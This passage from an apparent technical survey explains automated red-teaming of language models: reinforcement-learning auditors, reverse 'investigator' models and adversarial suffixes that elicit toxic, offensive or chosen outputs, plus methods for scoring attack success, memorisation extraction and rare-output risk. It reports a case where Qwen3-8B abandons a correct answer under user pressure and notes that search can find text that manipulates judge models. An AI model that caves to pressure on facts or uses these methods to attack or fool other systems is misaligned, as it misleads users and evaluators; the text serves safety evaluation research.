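The term with $\lambda_E$ is an entropy bonus, which rewards inputs that the current auditor was unlikely to write. The terms $B_i$ compare the input with every input from earlier in training. One counts shared sequences of words, and the other compares meanings using a model that turns sentences into vectors. If the auditor had already written "Who is the senator for Utah?", then "Who is the senator for Ohio?" would lose more reward for its wording, while "Which politician represents Utah in the Senate?" would lose more for its meaning.

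The entropy bonus does not take earlier inputs into account. If an auditor keeps cycling through the same 100 inputs, its entropy stays the same but its novelty reward falls. This is consistent with what Hong and colleagues found when they tested the terms separately. The entropy bonus alone slightly increased variety in meaning and did not change variety in wording, while all the terms together gave the most variety.

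The auditor in these experiments was a GPT-2 with 137 million parameters. When it added words to film reviews for another GPT-2 to continue, the novelty terms increased variety without reducing the number of successes. Against two instruction-following models, one of them Dolly-2-7B, they increased both variety and the number of successes. Hong and colleagues suggest that effective inputs are harder to find for these models, so exploration helps more. For comparison, they also tested a method that rewards variety in the target model's replies. It produced less varied inputs, because an auditor can get that reward with inputs it has already used.

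The small auditor found 196 inputs that led Llama-2-7B-chat to give replies classified as toxic, although this model had produced no toxic replies on a standard test. At least some of the 196 replies were misclassified, since the four examples in the main part of the paper are polite. In one, the model explains that a language model can't become a doctor, and the classifier puts the probability of toxicity at 94%.

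### CALM's reward for rare tokens

CALM rewards novelty in single tokens instead of whole sentences. Its objective has three parts:

$$\max_\pi\; J_A + \lambda_I J_I - \lambda_{\text{KL}} J_{\text{KL}}.$$

$J_A$ is the average task reward. For the senators, this reward is the any-name rule described earlier. $J_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL penalty, and $J_I$ is the part that encourages exploration.

To define $J_I$, Zheng and colleagues compare two distributions over tokens. $P(s)$ is the share of token $s$ in the inputs of the current auditor. $\rho(s)$, the policy cover, is a weighted sum of these shares over all earlier versions of the auditor. The objective is

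$$J_I = \sum_s \sqrt{\frac{P(s)}{\rho(s)}}.$$

A token adds more to this sum if earlier auditors rarely wrote it. Because of the square root, a token's first few uses add more than later ones, so spreading uses over many tokens tends to give a larger sum.

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each token, and the derivative of $J_I$ supplies one. Leaving out a constant factor of one half, it is

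$$R_I(s) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{P(s)\,\rho(s)}}.$$

If "Senator" makes up 4% of the current auditor's tokens and 1% of the earlier ones, its bonus is 50, while "harbour", at 0.04% and 0.01%, gets a bonus of 5,000. The bonuses change as the auditor changes, so CALM recomputes them at every update. Zheng and colleagues derive this procedure from the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which improves a curved objective by repeatedly optimising a straight-line approximation to it.

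#### Estimating rarity with two networks

CALM doesn't count tokens. It estimates their rarity with a technique called random network distillation. A network $g$ with fixed random weights turns a token's embedding $h$ into a vector, and a second network $\psi$ learns to predict that vector. The prediction becomes accurate for tokens that $\psi$ has met often and stays poor for the others, so the error indicates rarity. CALM uses two such pairs and multiplies their errors:

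$$\hat{R}_I(s) = \|\psi_1(h) - g_1(h)\| \cdot \|\psi_2(h) - g_2(h)\|.$$

The first predictor, $\psi_1$, learns throughout training, so its error reflects the whole history $\rho$. CALM resets the second predictor, $\psi_2$, to new starting weights at each update, after computing the errors for the latest batch. The error of $\psi_2$ therefore reflects only recent inputs, which stand for $P$. A token gets the largest bonus if it is rare in both the whole history and the recent inputs.

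With a vocabulary of only about 50,000 tokens, CALM could have counted how often the auditor had written each one. Unlike counts, the networks generalise between similar embeddings, so if the auditor has often written "senator", the error for "Senator" probably falls as well.

The bonus depends only on the token itself, not its neighbours. Rearranging a sentence therefore doesn't increase the bonus, but adding an odd word to a familiar sentence does. This may have encouraged inputs such as the Arkansas example quoted earlier, which mixes a state's name with nonsense, although one example can't establish the cause.

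#### Set-up and reward curves

The auditor is GPT-2. Zheng and colleagues train only its last two transformer blocks, which lets the whole procedure run on one graphics card. In each round, CALM samples inputs and replies, computes the task reward and the token bonuses, and updates the auditor with PPO. The four target models are GPT-2, Dolly-2-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

On the name task, both CALM and plain reinforcement learning converged towards a high reward as the number of queries grew. Zheng and colleagues plot the reward but give no table of final success rates. Because plain reinforcement learning also converged, the reward curves don't show that the auditor needs the token bonus to elicit senators' names. The argument for the bonus on this task depends on the coverage and entropy curves, which a later section examines.

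The methods differed more clearly on the second task. The input starts with a senator's name. The auditor continues it with words that must pass as clean but make the target model's reply contain an offensive word from a fixed list. On Llama-3-8B, CALM's success rate reached 50% after about 10,000 queries and passed 80% after about 15,000. CALM beat plain reinforcement learning and curiosity-driven red teaming on all four target models, by more than 35% on GPT-2 and 50% on Llama-3-8B.

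The novelty reward for sentences made plain reinforcement learning worse on this task, whereas Hong and colleagues had found that it did no harm or even helped. The weight of the novelty terms may not have suited this task, since Hong and colleagues warn that it may need tuning for each one. The reward for dissimilar sentences may also have guided the auditor poorly, because all inputs about one senator begin with the same name and so resemble each other whatever the auditor adds.

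Zheng and colleagues compared CALM only with other reinforcement learning methods and left evolutionary search to future work. Their results support using a bonus for rare tokens within reinforcement learning, but we can't tell from them whether an auditor needs fewer queries than a search without one.

### Working backwards from a chosen output

CALM's auditor earns the reward for any name on the list, so a researcher can't make it target a particular senator. Li and colleagues' auditor, which they call an investigator, takes the target output as part of its input and learns a distribution $p_\theta(x \mid o^*)$ over inputs that might produce that output.

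Earlier researchers had also trained models to work backwards. According to Li and colleagues, Pfau and colleagues pretrained a language model in 2023 to predict tokens in reverse order. Such a model can suggest what might come before a sentence in ordinary text, but it has no information specific to the target model. In the same year, Morris and colleagues trained a model to recover hidden text from a particular model's next-token probabilities. Their method requires far more information than a short string contains.

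#### Supervised training

Generating a model's output from an input is easy, so Li and colleagues used the target model, Llama-3.1-8B, to make training data for the reverse task. They took 1,000,000 passages of 64 tokens from a collection of web text and had the model continue each one by greedy decoding. They then trained an auditor, also based on Llama-3.1-8B, to write the passage when given its continuation.

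This stage trained the auditor to write inputs on the right subject. For a continuation about teaching, for example, it tended to produce text about education. But the target output often had a low probability given these inputs, because nothing in this stage rewards raising it.

#### Learning from comparisons

The second stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. For each target output, the auditor writes five inputs, and the target model computes the probability of the output after each. In any pair, the input that makes the output more probable is the winner $x^w$, and the other is the loser $x^l$. DPO then maximises

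$$\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x^w \mid o^*)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w \mid o^*)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x^l \mid o^*)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l \mid o^*)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's. The reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the auditor at the start of the stage, and comparing with it has the same effect as a KL penalty.

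Two inputs that fail to produce the target output can still form a useful training pair, because the auditor learns to write inputs more like the one that came closer. CALM would almost always give both a reward of 0.

#### A new strategy in each round

After DPO, the auditor often copied the target output into its input. The Frank–Wolfe stage repeats DPO several times and penalises inputs that earlier auditors would probably have written, as the section on objectives described. If $q^{(i)}$ is the auditor from round $i$, the combined auditor is

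$$p^{(i)}(x \mid o^*) = (1 - \eta_i)\, p^{(i-1)}(x \mid o^*) + \eta_i\, q^{(i)}(x \mid o^*).$$

With $\eta_i = 1/i$, every round has equal weight. Sampling from the mixture then means picking one of the auditors at random and letting it write the input. CALM's bonus comes from the same algorithm, but it penalises familiar tokens, while this method penalises whole inputs that are familiar for a given target.

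One target output was a description of the red panda. The first auditor repeated most of the description. The second wrote something like an entry in a reference book, with common names, size and weight, and the third wrote a news item about a genetic study. The last two inputs also included some of the facts, but they led up to the description instead of repeating it.

Li and colleagues tested the auditors on 4,096 new continuations. Higher log-probabilities and higher entropies are better:

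| Auditor | Average log-probability | Best of several samples | Entropy of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| Round 1 (DPO) | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| Round 2 | −1.406 | −1.067 | 2.578 |
| Round 3 | −1.255 | −0.885 | 1.662 |
| Round 4 | −1.015 | −0.599 | 1.088 |
| All four rounds combined | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

The log-probabilities look like averages per token, since the targets are long. If so, the DPO auditor gives each token a typical probability of about 40%, and the combined auditor gives it 32%. The order reverses when each method can try several inputs and keep the best, with 54% for DPO and 59% for the combined auditor. A varied set of mediocre strategies can be more useful than one good strategy if the researcher can make several attempts.

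#### Exact strings

In another test, the target model had to produce each of 574 strings from a safety test set exactly, under greedy decoding. The auditor could choose the best of 25 inputs for each string. Its success rate was 2.6% after supervised training on ordinary chat conversations and 98.8% after DPO on 5,000 similar strings. The rate stayed above 95% in each later round.

The published example from each of the four rounds contains the target string and an instruction to repeat it. The wording becomes more varied from round to round, but the strategy hardly changes. ARCA's rule against shared tokens would exclude all four examples. The high rates therefore show mainly that an auditor can learn to phrase a request for repetition, and they aren't comparable with ARCA's rates on senators' names.

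A small auditor with one billion parameters was enough to elicit all the strings after ten rounds of DPO. Running DPO for too long could make performance drop sharply, with the auditor producing gibberish. Li and colleagues attribute this to training pairs that had lost nearly all their variety.

### Learning one suffix for many questions

The policy can be simpler than a language model. *Universal Adversarial Suffixes for Language Models* (2025) uses PPO to learn a single suffix of 4, 6 or 10 tokens that makes a model answer classification questions wrongly. Its policy is a table with one score for each vocabulary token at each position, and it samples the token at each position independently. Like GBDA, it therefore can't produce two good suffixes without also producing mixtures of them.

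The reward is high when the correct answer becomes improbable in all its forms, such as "yes", "Yes" and "correct". For a question $x$ and suffix $s$, it simplifies to

$$R(s) = -\log \sum_{\tilde{y}} \frac{p(\tilde{y} \mid x, s)}{p(\tilde{y} \mid \text{no question})},$$

where $\tilde{y}$ runs over the forms of the correct answer. Dividing by the probability without a question keeps a common form from dominating. If "yes" normally has a probability of 0.2 and "correct" 0.01, a fall by half in either one matters equally when both start at their normal level. With only one form per answer, the division would subtract a constant and have no effect on which suffix is best.

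The paper calls the target model a black box, but computing the reward requires the probabilities it assigns to the answers. Other terms reward fluent suffixes and discourage the policy from settling too early.

The table shows how suffixes of four tokens changed the accuracy of Qwen2-1.5B, in percentage points:

| Task | Universal triggers | AutoPrompt | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
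| Sentiment | −7 | −8 | −14 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | −15 | −3 | −22 |
| Are two sentences paraphrases? | −21 | −4 | −46 |
| Yes/no questions | −8 | −1 | −11 |
| Physical common sense | −16 | −4 | −4 |

Reinforcement learning gave the largest drop in accuracy on four of the five tasks, and gradient-based triggers did better on the fifth. On the paraphrase task, accuracy fell from 74% to 28%, well below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, so the suffix must have pushed the model towards the wrong answer. The results have no margins of error, so the smaller differences are hard to interpret.

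The suffixes transferred erratically between models. The suffix learned on Qwen2 lowered Phi-1.5's sentiment accuracy by 31 points, more than twice the drop on Qwen2 itself. One learned on Phi-1.5 raised TinyLlama's accuracy on yes/no questions by 15 points. TinyLlama scored between 50% and 53% on four of the five tasks without a suffix, so changes in its accuracy may mean little. *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation* (Soor, Ghosh and Sur, 2025) approaches the same problem with a continuous relaxation instead of reinforcement learning.

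### Eliciting a phrase over several turns

Some outputs may be easier to reach through a conversation than with one message. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, train an auditor that writes a message, reads the reply and writes again. Their method, EMBER, gives the reward at the end of the conversation and updates only the probabilities of the auditor's own tokens.

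EMBER replaces the value function with a comparison inside a group. The auditor writes several messages for the same starting point, and each gets the advantage

$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight messages succeed, the successes get an advantage of 1.73 and the failures −0.58. If all eight fail, the auditor learns nothing from them.

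In one task, the auditor tries to get the target model to retract a correct answer and say something like "I made a mistake". In a published example, Qwen3-8B correctly says that Novak Djokovic won the Australian Open in 2021. The auditor objects, but the model stands by its answer. The auditor then insists that Alexander Zverev won, and the model apologises and agrees.

The average success rate over five target models was 45% on this task. It was 19% on a second task, where the goal was to make the model forget a preference the user had stated earlier, and 77% on a third, which used the 574 strings from the safety test set. These averages use the better of two versions of the auditor for each model, one that writes a single message and one that writes two. Older, fixed test questions almost never worked on the newer models in the first task. But in the second task they succeeded 25% of the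 time on average, more often than the trained auditor.

More turns usually gave fewer successes for the same number of queries. The auditor's instructions had a large effect. On one model, the success rate on the retraction task was below 10% when the auditor had to infer the goal from the rewards, about 40% when its instructions stated the goal, and close to 80% when it also had to write down a strategy before each message. A good description of the goal makes the first successes less rare, which may matter as much as the choice of learning algorithm.

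Huang and colleagues used no KL penalty and no novelty reward across inputs, and their auditors usually settled on one pattern. On the retraction task, the pattern was an indignant message beginning "Wait a minute" and saying the answer is wrong. Auditors trained on just one question still succeeded about 30% of the time on average, and different questions led to different patterns. Training several auditors separately is therefore a simple way to get variety, though it takes a lot of compute.

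### The cost of one more target

ARCA, GCG and GCQ start afresh for every target output. An auditor like that of Li and colleagues requires a large investment at the start, after which a new target costs only a few samples. Researchers call this amortising the search. If training takes $C$ runs of the target model, a new target takes $a$ runs with the auditor, and a separate search takes $c$ runs, the auditor needs fewer runs in total after

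$$n = \frac{C}{c - a}$$

targets.

Li and colleagues used 1,000,000 continuations for supervised training. If each of the four later rounds scored five inputs for all 25,000 training strings, that adds 500,000 runs, for a total of 1.5 million. With 25 samples per new target and a gradient counted as three runs, the break-even points are roughly as follows:

| Separate search | Runs per target | Break-even |
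|---|---|---|
| GCG, 500 steps of 512 candidates | 257,500 | 6 targets |
| ARCA, three-token input, all 50 passes | 19,200 | 78 targets |
| GCQ, commercial test | about 650 | 2,400 targets |

These figures show only the scale of the difference. The first two rows are based on a search's full budget, although many searches stop earlier, and GCQ's low figure depends on starting from repetitions of the target. The estimate also leaves out the updates to the auditor's weights. With an 8-billion-parameter auditor, these updates take more computation than the queries do, but they don't matter to someone who pays only for queries.

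An auditor of this kind would therefore use about as much compute as ARCA for the names of 100 senators. It would be a good choice for thousands of strings but not for a single name.

The savings also depend on how similar the new targets are to the training data. The auditor trained only on chat conversations elicited 2.6% of the safety test strings and became useful for them only after DPO on similar strings. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, an auditor trained on 140,000 recorded conversations could be used for all three tasks, but it averaged only about 10% on the retraction task and never succeeded on the forgotten preferences. Their reinforcement learning needed only a few thousand queries per task but had to start again for each one. They estimate that the shared auditor might become more efficient than reinforcement learning when there are more than 100 different goals.

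CALM's auditor can be reused to write more inputs for the same set of names, but its training gives it no way to target one name, and a different set would need new training. An auditor may also need retraining when the target model changes. With the best of 25 inputs written for Llama-3.1-8B, Li and colleagues elicited 75.8% of the fixed strings from the larger Llama-3.3-70B, but only about 10% from GPT-4o and 12% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

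## Scoring success on a single target

Li and colleagues report 75.8% for Llama-3.3-70B, counting a string as elicited if any of 25 inputs produced it. ARCA's 72% on the senators' names is an average over single runs. Comparing the two figures directly would be misleading, because a method that succeeds on 10% of single attempts succeeds at least once in 25 independent attempts 93% of the time. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many conclusions about which attack works better, or which system is safer, rest on comparisons of figures that aren't comparable or on measurements of low validity.

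### One input, six scores

Suppose the target output is "John Cornyn", and a model answers some input in three ways. Half of the sampled replies are "Ted Cruz", 30% are "Senator John Cornyn of Texas", and 20% are "John Cornyn" and nothing else. The same input then gets very different scores:

| Score | Value |
|---|---|
| Exact match under greedy decoding | 0 |
| Log-probability of the target | −1.61 |
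| Probability of an exact match under sampling | 20% |
| Probability that the name appears anywhere in the reply | 50% |
| At least one exact match in 10 samples | 89% |
| A judge's verdict on whether the reply names a Texas senator | 100% |

Exact match under greedy decoding is easy to check, but it considers only the most likely token at each step. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B, an open model. Top-k sampling reproduced a 50-token passage with a probability of 16.2%, but greedy decoding did not reproduce it. Given the correct preceding tokens, every token in the passage ranked first except the 37th, which ranked second. Greedy decoding chose a different token there and never returned to the passage.

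The target's log-probability measures how close an input came to producing it, and one run of the model gives the exact value. It covers only one wording, so if 30% of replies express the target in a longer phrase, they add nothing to the score. It also falls as the target gets longer. A model that gives every target token a probability of 0.9 produces a three-token target 73% of the time and a 20-token target 12% of the time. Averaging per token removes this effect, but the average no longer shows how often the model produces the whole target.

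The probability of sampling the target depends on the decoding settings. In the example, a temperature of 0.5 would cut exact matches from 20% to about 11%, assuming the first token determines the rest of the reply.

Looking for the name anywhere in the reply allows for other wordings. It also accepts "I'm not sure whether you mean John Cornyn", and a longer reply has more chances to include the name. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used three measures of whether a model gives away a piece of information:

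- The probability of one specific sentence takes a single run of the model to compute, but it misses the same information in a different word order.
- The probability of a keyword at its place in that sentence is just as cheap and usually higher, but it assumes that someone can write the beginning of the model's reply.
- The share of sampled replies that contain the keyword anywhere is closest to what the researchers wanted to know, and by far the most expensive to measure.

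A judge is useful when acceptable replies have no string in common. In a second version of their task, Li and colleagues specify a question and the answer they want. For example, the question might be "Why do veins appear blue?" and the answer the mistaken claim that deoxygenated blood is the cause. The judge, a verifier model, computes the probability of that answer from the target model's reply. Any wording can succeed, but the score depends on the verifier's accuracy.

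### Averaging over runs, lengths and targets

A success rate is usually an average over random seeds, input lengths and targets. For the online comments, Jones and colleagues ran ARCA with five seeds per comment and inputs of two to eight tokens.

An average over seeds doesn't show whether the failures fall on the same targets. ARCA's 72% could come from 72 senators elicited in every run and 28 elicited in none, in which case repeating the search would elicit no more names. If instead the search succeeded in 72% of runs for every name, five runs would elicit nearly all of them. How precisely the average estimates success on other names also depends on which case holds. Five runs on each of 100 names amount to only 100 independent observations in the first case, with a standard error of 4.5 percentage points, but 500 in the second, with a standard error of 2.

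Averaging over input lengths can understate what a method can do when researchers are free to choose the length. A method that succeeds on 30% of targets with two-token inputs and 90% with eight-token inputs averages 60%, but a researcher would use eight tokens and succeed on 90%. A success rate also depends on the mix of targets. Most of the comments in the ARCA experiment had three tokens and were the hardest to produce, so a single figure for all comments would mostly reflect that group.

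#### The normalised rate

Some targets may be impossible to elicit with any permitted input, and counting them as failures lowers every optimizer's success rate. The normalised rates therefore exclude every target that no optimizer reached in any run. For three-token comments on GPT-2, these rates are 58% for ARCA, 29% for AutoPrompt and 4% for GBDA.

These figures are much higher than the plain ones. GBDA's plain rate was below 1%, which suggests that all the searches together reached only about a quarter of the comments, or fewer. On that estimate ARCA's plain rate was roughly 15% at most. (This is approximate, because the published figures are averages over several input lengths.)

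The normalised rate also depends on which optimizers are compared. Suppose that optimizer A always elicits 40 of 100 targets, and optimizer B always elicits 20 of those 40. Their normalised rates are 100% and 50%. If a third optimizer is added and elicits 40 different targets, the denominator doubles and the rates fall to 50% and 25%. Running more seeds can also lower the rates, because a target that A reaches in one run out of five adds one to the denominator but only a fifth of a success to A's total. Optimizers in the same comparison share a denominator, so it doesn't affect their order, but normalised rates from different papers aren't comparable.

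### Hits and misses in repeated queries

If an input produces the target with probability $p$ per query, the chance of at least one hit in $n$ independent queries is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

If an input produces the target with probability $p = 0.001$ per sample, the chance of at least one hit in $n = 1{,}000$ samples is 63%, even though the expected number of hits is one. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 samples. An "at least one hit" score rises with the number of samples even if the input stays the same, so it means little without $n$.

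The formula also gives an upper limit on the success rate after a run of failures. If the true rate were 0.3%, 1,000 queries would contain no hit only about 5% of the time. After 1,000 queries without a hit, the 95% upper limit is therefore about 0.3%, and after $n$ such queries it is roughly $3/n$. A service that received a million such queries could still produce the target about 3,000 times. The limit applies only to the input tested, or to the distribution the inputs came from, so a search may still find an input that works every time.

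Picking the best of many inputs creates the opposite error, an overestimated success rate. Suppose 1,000 inputs all have a true rate of 1%, and a researcher draws ten replies to each. About four inputs will produce two or more hits by luck, giving them a measured rate of at least 20%. Estimating the rate from fresh replies to the selected inputs removes this bias.

#### (n, p)-discoverable extraction

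Hayes and colleagues built a measure of memorisation from this arithmetic. They split a training text into a beginning, which serves as the input, and a continuation, which is the target output. The text is $(n, p)$-discoverably extractable if $n$ independent queries produce the exact continuation at least once with probability $p$ or more. When a single query succeeds with probability $p_z$, this requires

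$$n \ge \frac{\log(1 - p)}{\log(1 - p_z)}.$$

Sending 14 queries gives a 90% chance of extracting the passage with a probability of 16.2%. This number can be calculated without sending the queries, because one run of the model gives $p_z$. Hayes and colleagues checked this calculation by generating 1,000 continuations for each of 250 texts, and the observed frequencies matched the formula.

They then tested 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which formed part of the models' training data, with 50 tokens as input and 50 as target. Pythia 2.8B reproduced 1.3% of the continuations under greedy decoding. Under top-k sampling (k = 40) with enough queries, the share rose to a maximum of 9.04%. It presumably rises no further because this method can never produce a continuation that contains a token ranked below the top 40. For Pythia 12B, the two figures were 3.07% and 16.07%.

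The greedy rate can also overstate how much a user limited to a few queries will extract. If a text counts only when it is almost certain to appear ($p = 0.999$), matching Pythia 2.8B's greedy rate takes more than 169 queries per text. Even at $p = 0.5$, it takes more than 17. The choice of score also reversed one comparison between models. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, but GPT-Neo always had the higher extraction rate at the same $n$ and $p$.

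When $n$ is large, a model may produce a text by luck. As a control, Hayes and colleagues used 10,000 emails from a spam collection that the model had not seen. With $p = 0.9$ and 500,000 queries, the model reproduced 0.3% of these, compared with 4.4% of the training emails. The difference is more than tenfold, though spam and office email may also differ in how predictable they are. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same definition to models that need not generate text from left to right. It computes $p_z$ by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens, each taken at the step in which the model fills that token in.

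### Outputs too rare to sample

These experiments fix the input and let the replies vary. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) varies the input instead. It estimates how likely an input drawn at random from a given distribution is to make the model output a particular token under greedy decoding.

Wu and Hilton chose tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and allowed 65,536 runs of the model per estimate. If a token has a probability of 10⁻⁶, there is only about a 6% chance that any of 65,536 random inputs will produce it, so plain sampling nearly always estimates zero, both for this token and for one a thousand times rarer. They could check their estimates because they used tiny models of one to four layers, which they had run on more than four billion random inputs.

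Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution $q$, under which the output is more common, and corrects for the change with weights:

$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[f(x) = t] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\, \mathbf{1}[f(x) = t]\right].$$

Suppose the model outputs the token only after inputs that make up one millionth of the original distribution, and $q$ raises their share to 10%. Each hit then gets a weight of 10⁻⁵. A tenth of the samples are hits, so the average over all samples is 10⁻⁶, which is the true probability. One of Wu and Hilton's two versions uses gradients, as GCG does, to move towards useful inputs. Researchers could use most search methods this way, provided they can compute each input's probability under both distributions.

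The alternative is to estimate the probability that a random input produces the target token, without finding an input that does. In Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), Wu and Hilton record the model's final internal activations for many random inputs, split each recording into two uncorrelated parts, and recombine parts from different inputs. From 65,536 recordings they get more than four billion artificial ones, and they count how many would lead to the target token. QLD assumes the two parts are independent, which may be wrong. It did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling.

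Importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the target output, which is computationally infeasible for some models. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. The probability of a given hash is still easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the test and found that importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an auditor would not know. They needed this adjustment because their loss is infinite for an estimate of zero. For a true probability $q_t$ and an estimate $\hat{q}$, the loss is

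$$\frac{q_t}{\hat{q}} - \ln\frac{q_t}{\hat{q}} - 1.$$

It is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high.

Parulekar and Liu designed a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the evaluator choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. When the penalties were about equal, their own estimator, which samples artificial activations in stages, did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When the penalty for underestimates was much heavier, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. An auditor who worries more about missing a failure than about raising a false alarm would therefore choose a different estimator from one who wants the most accurate figure.

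Importance sampling also works when the input is fixed and the replies vary. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) makes unwanted replies more common by altering the model's activations, then reweights the results. For most inputs, its estimates from 1,000 samples agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples.

### Forecasting the worst of many inputs

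A developer who has tested 1,000 inputs may want to know what will happen with 100,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues call the chance that an input leads to a given behaviour its elicitation probability, and they forecast the highest elicitation probability in a larger set. Only the riskiest inputs matter for this, so they convert each elicitation probability into a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p).$$

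Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of inputs. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it.

For example, suppose the elicitation probability is 0.0001 for the riskiest input in 100 and 0.001 for the riskiest in 1,000. The negative logarithm falls from 9.2 to 6.9, three quarters of its earlier value. The line implies that it is multiplied by three quarters again each time the number of inputs grows tenfold. The forecast is therefore about 0.006 for the riskiest input in 10,000 and 0.02 for the riskiest in 100,000.

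Jones, Tong and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with generated requests for hazardous information. When they used 900 inputs to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. In a smaller experiment, where a reply counted if it contained a keyword anywhere, they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 0.5 in 75% of cases.

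The forecasts assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the tested ones, but a search is designed to look outside that distribution. It can find an input so unusual that no user would send it, which Jones, Tong and colleagues count as a false positive, and it can miss a behaviour that users will encounter. A search's success rate is therefore not an estimate of how often the output will occur in use.

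### When a model judges the replies

When a study counts a success as soon as the judge flags any one reply, the chance of a false success grows with the number of replies. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of replies, 100 replies that all lack the wanted behaviour have an 87% chance of containing at least one flagged reply, so this scoring rule most favours methods that produce many samples.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured this effect in research on harmful replies. It multiplied each method's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that were harmful, which lowered several rates considerably. In one comparison, the method with the highest reported rate, which samples many variants of an input, had the lowest rate after the correction. The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies for each target instead of stopping at the first. If 60% of flagged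 replies are harmful and the judge's errors are independent, there is a 94% chance that at least one of three flagged replies is harmful. But replies to the same input tend to resemble each other, so the judge may well make the same mistake on all three.

Researchers who have checked a sample of replies by hand can also correct the average. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of successes and wrongly flags 10% of failures. With a true success rate $s$, it will report

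$$0.9s + 0.1(1 - s).$$

A reported 30% then corresponds to a true rate of 25%, and a reported 12% to only 2.5%. The distortion is greatest at low rates, where most of the flagged replies are false alarms.

This correction works only if the error rates hold for the replies the search produces. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested 15 ways of manipulating judges and found significant vulnerabilities across various tasks. None of the eight defences tested offered the best balance of robustness, usefulness and cost, and the results depended on the judge model and the wording of its instructions. A search rewarded by a judge's verdict could unintentionally find text that manipulates the judge, as ARCA did with the toxicity classifier.

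### Controls and budgets

Even an accurate success rate needs a baseline, and the simplest is the same request without the learned suffix. For example, when asked for a random four-digit number, Llama-2-13B-chat answers 4529 by default, so a search for a suffix that elicits 4529 would succeed with almost any text that didn't change the answer.

Comparing a search with random suffixes of the same length shows whether the search does better than chance, but only if both test the same number of suffixes. A GCG run of 250 steps with 512 candidates per step tests 128,000 suffixes. If one random suffix in 100,000 worked, a random sample of 128,000 would contain at least one success 72% of the time.

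Directly instructing the model to say the string tests whether the model can produce it, which can help explain why a search failed. In *Claudini*'s random-token test, the 15-token suffix is long enough to ask the model to repeat the 10-token target. *Claudini* therefore treats the task as achievable, and the high losses of most optimizers reflect weak searches more than impossible targets.

All these comparisons have to keep the text around the suffix the same, including the chat template, which marks where the user's words begin and end. The suffix also has to split into the same tokens when someone enters it as text. The *Claudini* test applies this condition to the targets too, and leaves out random sequences that the tokenizer would split differently.

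A fair comparison gives each method the same budget, measured in FLOPs if computation is the main constraint and in queries if a service charges for each one. Jones, Tong and colleagues compared inputs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, Sonnet's inputs were better for the same number of queries, but Haiku was the better choice for the same money because it could write ten times as many.

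The targets used for scoring should differ from those used to develop or tune the method. *Claudini* tuned earlier optimizers automatically on Qwen-2.5-7B, and the best configuration reached a loss of 1.41 during tuning. On new random targets for the same model, the best tuned optimizer had a loss of 2.24.

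## Measuring how much of a set has been covered

CALM's auditor model chooses which senator to elicit and earns the same reward for any of them. An auditor that succeeds on every query may therefore have elicited 100 names or only one. A researcher has to count the hits for each name to tell these cases apart.

For a set of $N$ names, let $c_i$ be the number of queries whose reply contains name $i$. Set coverage is the number of non-zero entries in the list of counts $c = (c_1, \dots, c_N)$:

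$$\|c\|_0 = \#\{i : c_i > 0\}.$$

Coverage, the number of names with at least one hit, is also called the L0 norm of the hit counts. A name with one hit adds as much to coverage as a name with a thousand, so coverage doesn't show how evenly the hits are spread.

Coverage entropy does. It uses each name's share of all hits, $q_i = c_i / \sum_j c_j$:

$$H = -\sum_{i:\, c_i > 0} q_i \ln q_i.$$

The entropy is 0 when every hit is on one name and $\ln N$ (4.61 for 100 names) when the hits are spread equally over all $N$ names. Its exponential, $e^H$, is easier to interpret. It is the effective number of names, or how many equally frequent names would have the same entropy. Ecologists use the same measure for the variety of species in a habitat.

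Neither measure accounts for failed queries. If an auditor gets five hits in 10,000 queries, each on a different name, its coverage and effective number are both 5. An auditor with 10,000 hits spread evenly over five names gets the same figures, so researchers should also report the success rate. The permitted reply length also matters, because one long reply listing the members of the Senate could cover dozens of names.

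### Four names, two auditors

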